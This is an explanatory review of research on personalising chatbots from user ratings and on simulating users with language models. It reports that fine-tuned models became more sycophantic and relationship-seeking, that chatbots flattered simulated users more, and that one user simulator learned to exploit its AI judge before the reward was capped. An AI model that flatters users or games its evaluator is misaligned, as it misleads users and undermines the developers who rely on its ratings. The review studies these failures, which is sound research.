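### Length and flattery

Length accounted for part of the participants' preferences. First replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic one and 355 from the two fine-tuned ones. Participants tended to choose longer replies, with the odds rising by 57% for every 100 characters of extra length. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' extra 49 characters would multiply their odds against the generic model by 1.25. The actual multipliers were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one. The prompted model's shorter replies would give a multiplier of 0.82, close to the actual 0.80.

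This calculation probably overstates the effect of length, because longer replies may also contain more useful content. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on first choices, rankings and ratings. The pooled model lost more of its advantage. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

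Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on seeking a relationship with the user and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. With length held constant, each point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each point of specificity with one 4.9 points higher. The extra sycophancy was therefore associated with about 1.1 rating points and the extra specificity with about 2.2.

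The participants therefore rewarded useful detail most but also rewarded flattery, and training on their ratings increased both. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 may have gone wrong in a similar way. The PRISM-X conversations lasted only minutes, so they do not show whether users would still welcome the flattery after months of use.

Participants' behaviour was an even less reliable guide to their preferences than their ratings were. Signals such as which model they wrote to first after the opening replies, or how much they wrote to each, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. Participants were also more willing to have a chatbot learn from their written instructions and ratings (average acceptability 74 out of 100) than from demographic data, old chats, psychological traits or camera recordings of their reactions (53).

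### A simulated twin for each participant

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their own description of their values and their 2023 statement about how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations with them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models on the same topics before ranking the models.

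The simulation worked well for the group as a whole. The researchers estimated each model's chance of being ranked first, once from the human rankings and once from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it had its own conversations. The only error in the order came when GPT-4o read the real conversations and put the pooled model just ahead of the individual one.

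Predictions for individual people were much worse. Kirk and colleagues scored them with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models form six pairs. τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and random guessing averages 0. If two rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, τ is 0.33.

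People are not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers needed a realistic upper limit. They turned each participant's 0 to 100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given the same conversations.

| Source of the predicted ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
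| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
| One fixed ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | 59% | about 31% |

The last row, calculated from the human results, is for a hypothetical simulator that ignores the participants' profiles and always gives the group's overall order: individual, pooled, generic, prompted. This fixed ranking would match people's rankings better than GPT-4o did after its own conversations, and nearly as well as GPT-4o did when it read the real ones. The comparison favors the fixed ranking, which comes from the same people it predicts. Even so, playing a particular person gave GPT-4o little or no advantage over knowing what people prefer on average.

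Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order in which it saw the models. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 45% of the time and the model in last position best 7% of the time. When it read the real conversations, the figures were 34% and 15%. Without position bias, each position would get 25%. The participants were close to this, ranking the model in last position best 29% of the time and those in each of the other positions 23% to 24% of the time.

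### How good averages can hide bad predictions

Position bias can ruin individual predictions while hardly affecting the average. In any single trial, a model's position could easily decide the favourite. But the researchers shuffled the models for each trial, so every model benefited from first position about equally often, and the effect largely cancelled out over 1,855 trials.

A simulator can also match a group's preferences without any information about its individual members. If a group is split 60 to 40, as in the earlier example of short and long answers, random choices in those proportions reproduce the split but agree with a randomly chosen member only 52% of the time. Averaging more of these choices does not show what any one person prefers.

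The users simulated by GPT-4o and the real participants were also more likely to rank a conversation best if it was longer, more specific or more sycophantic, and the effects were about the same size in both groups. The fine-tuned models' conversations had more of all three qualities, so these shared preferences would put those models ahead of the generic model even if the simulation captured nothing about individuals. A high correlation is also easier to reach with only four models, two of them nearly tied and the other two clearly behind.

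A simulator like this may be good enough for a developer choosing between two general-purpose models. But personalisation depends on how a person differs from the average, and the simulator predicted those differences poorly. A policy trained for one person with the simulator's rewards would mostly learn common tastes, along with GPT-4o's assumptions about people with a certain profile. Showing the models in several orders and averaging the results would reduce the position bias but would not supply the missing information about the person.

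P-DPO had a larger lead over ordinary DPO in its original PRISM test, where it won 62% to 66% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o in the role of the users. The simulated judge cannot fully explain the larger lead, because GPT-4o's judgments also put the two fine-tuned models close together in the twin experiment. The original test was also small.

### Simulated conversations

A simulated user that writes messages as well as judging replies can also distort what it is supposed to measure. As the simulated user, GPT-4o often wrote about general policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work. Some topics came up only with the real participants, including abortion, Israel and Palestine, and news too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the participants did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing.

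The simulated users were also more sycophantic towards the chatbot than the participants, averaging 3.4 on a 1 to 10 scale against the participants' 1.2. Their messages were long and polished, and they averaged 2.3 for naturalness against the participants' 7.3. They tended to repeat details from their profiles word for word.

The chatbots responded to this behaviour by being more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated with simulated users than with people. In the human conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to make the chatbot's next reply more sycophantic, but in the simulated ones it had the opposite effect. A developer who used simulated conversations to check for growing sycophancy could therefore miss the pattern that occurs with people.

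GPT-4o with a written profile is a simple simulator, and Kirk and colleagues do not present it as the best possible. Several teams have since trained simulators on what real users wrote.

### Simulators trained on real behaviour

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, argue that imitating someone's wording teaches a model their habits of expression, such as a fondness for emojis, but not their views. They train an 8-billion-parameter model to describe the user's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating. An AI judge rewards both descriptions that fit what the person actually wrote and full responses that make the same points.

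The researchers tested HumanLM on six collections of real writing, including news comments, book reviews and messages to chatbots. An AI judge scored how well each simulated response matched the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model and 10.4 for the best alternative. Although HumanLM scored highest, its responses usually failed to match what the person said.

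In a live test, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with responses from HumanLM and two other simulators. All three simulators had short profiles of the participants, based on their answers to a few questions. Participants judged HumanLM's response the most similar to their own 41% of the time, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two. They did not choose between chatbot answers, so the test provides little evidence about whether HumanLM could predict such choices.

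In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded their simulator for writing messages that an AI judge could not tell apart from the real user's, because a person could reply to the same message in many ways. They limited the reward for messages that the judge found more convincing than the real ones, because the simulator had learned to exploit the judge in early experiments.

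One simulator was trained on PRISM conversations and tested on participants left out of training. Human evaluators read some of a participant's earlier messages, then guessed which of two other messages, one real and one simulated, the participant had written. They picked the simulated message 57% of the time. For a simulator trained the same way on Reddit comments, the figure was 50%, which means the evaluators could not tell the difference.

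These simulators sound far more natural than GPT-4o did in the twin experiment, but they can still be poor at predicting what a person would say. One version of the PRISM simulator scored only 4.7% for how closely its messages matched the content of the real ones. Evaluators who prefer the imitation to the original are also judging what seems typical of the person, and people often say things that are not typical of them.

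A simulator that rates the chatbot comes closer to a reward oracle. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built such simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the chatbot's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The original users had not rated the replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the ratings from what each user wrote next.

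The team then compared the simulator's ratings with those of real users in 909 other conversations on maths tutoring and document writing. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Size of simulator | Prompted to act as a user | Trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models. The improvement for the largest was not statistically significant, and on maths tutoring the prompted version did slightly better. A correlation of 0.4 also leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

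The trained simulator's ratings still worked as a reward. Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant through simulated conversations and measured the share of requirements on a checklist that its answers met. That share rose from 28.8% to 41.4% with the simulator's ratings, and to 41.1% when a separate AI judge rated the same kind of conversations. The difference between the two results is too small to matter, but doing without the judge cut the computation by more than half. An AI model checked the answers against the checklist, so the experiment does not show whether real users would have been more satisfied.

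This simulator receives a description of the user's task but no information about the user's tastes. It represents a typical person with that task, so it could replace a general reward model but not an oracle for one individual.

Training has therefore made simulated users write more like people and rate chatbots somewhat more like them. None of the three studies tested whether a simulator can predict which of several responses a particular person would choose. Kirk and colleagues have released their human and simulated data, so other researchers could give a trained simulator the same ranking task. To be useful for personalisation, it would have to score clearly above 0.18, the result of using one fixed ranking for everyone. The participants' own consistency of 0.57 is a rough guide to how high it could score.
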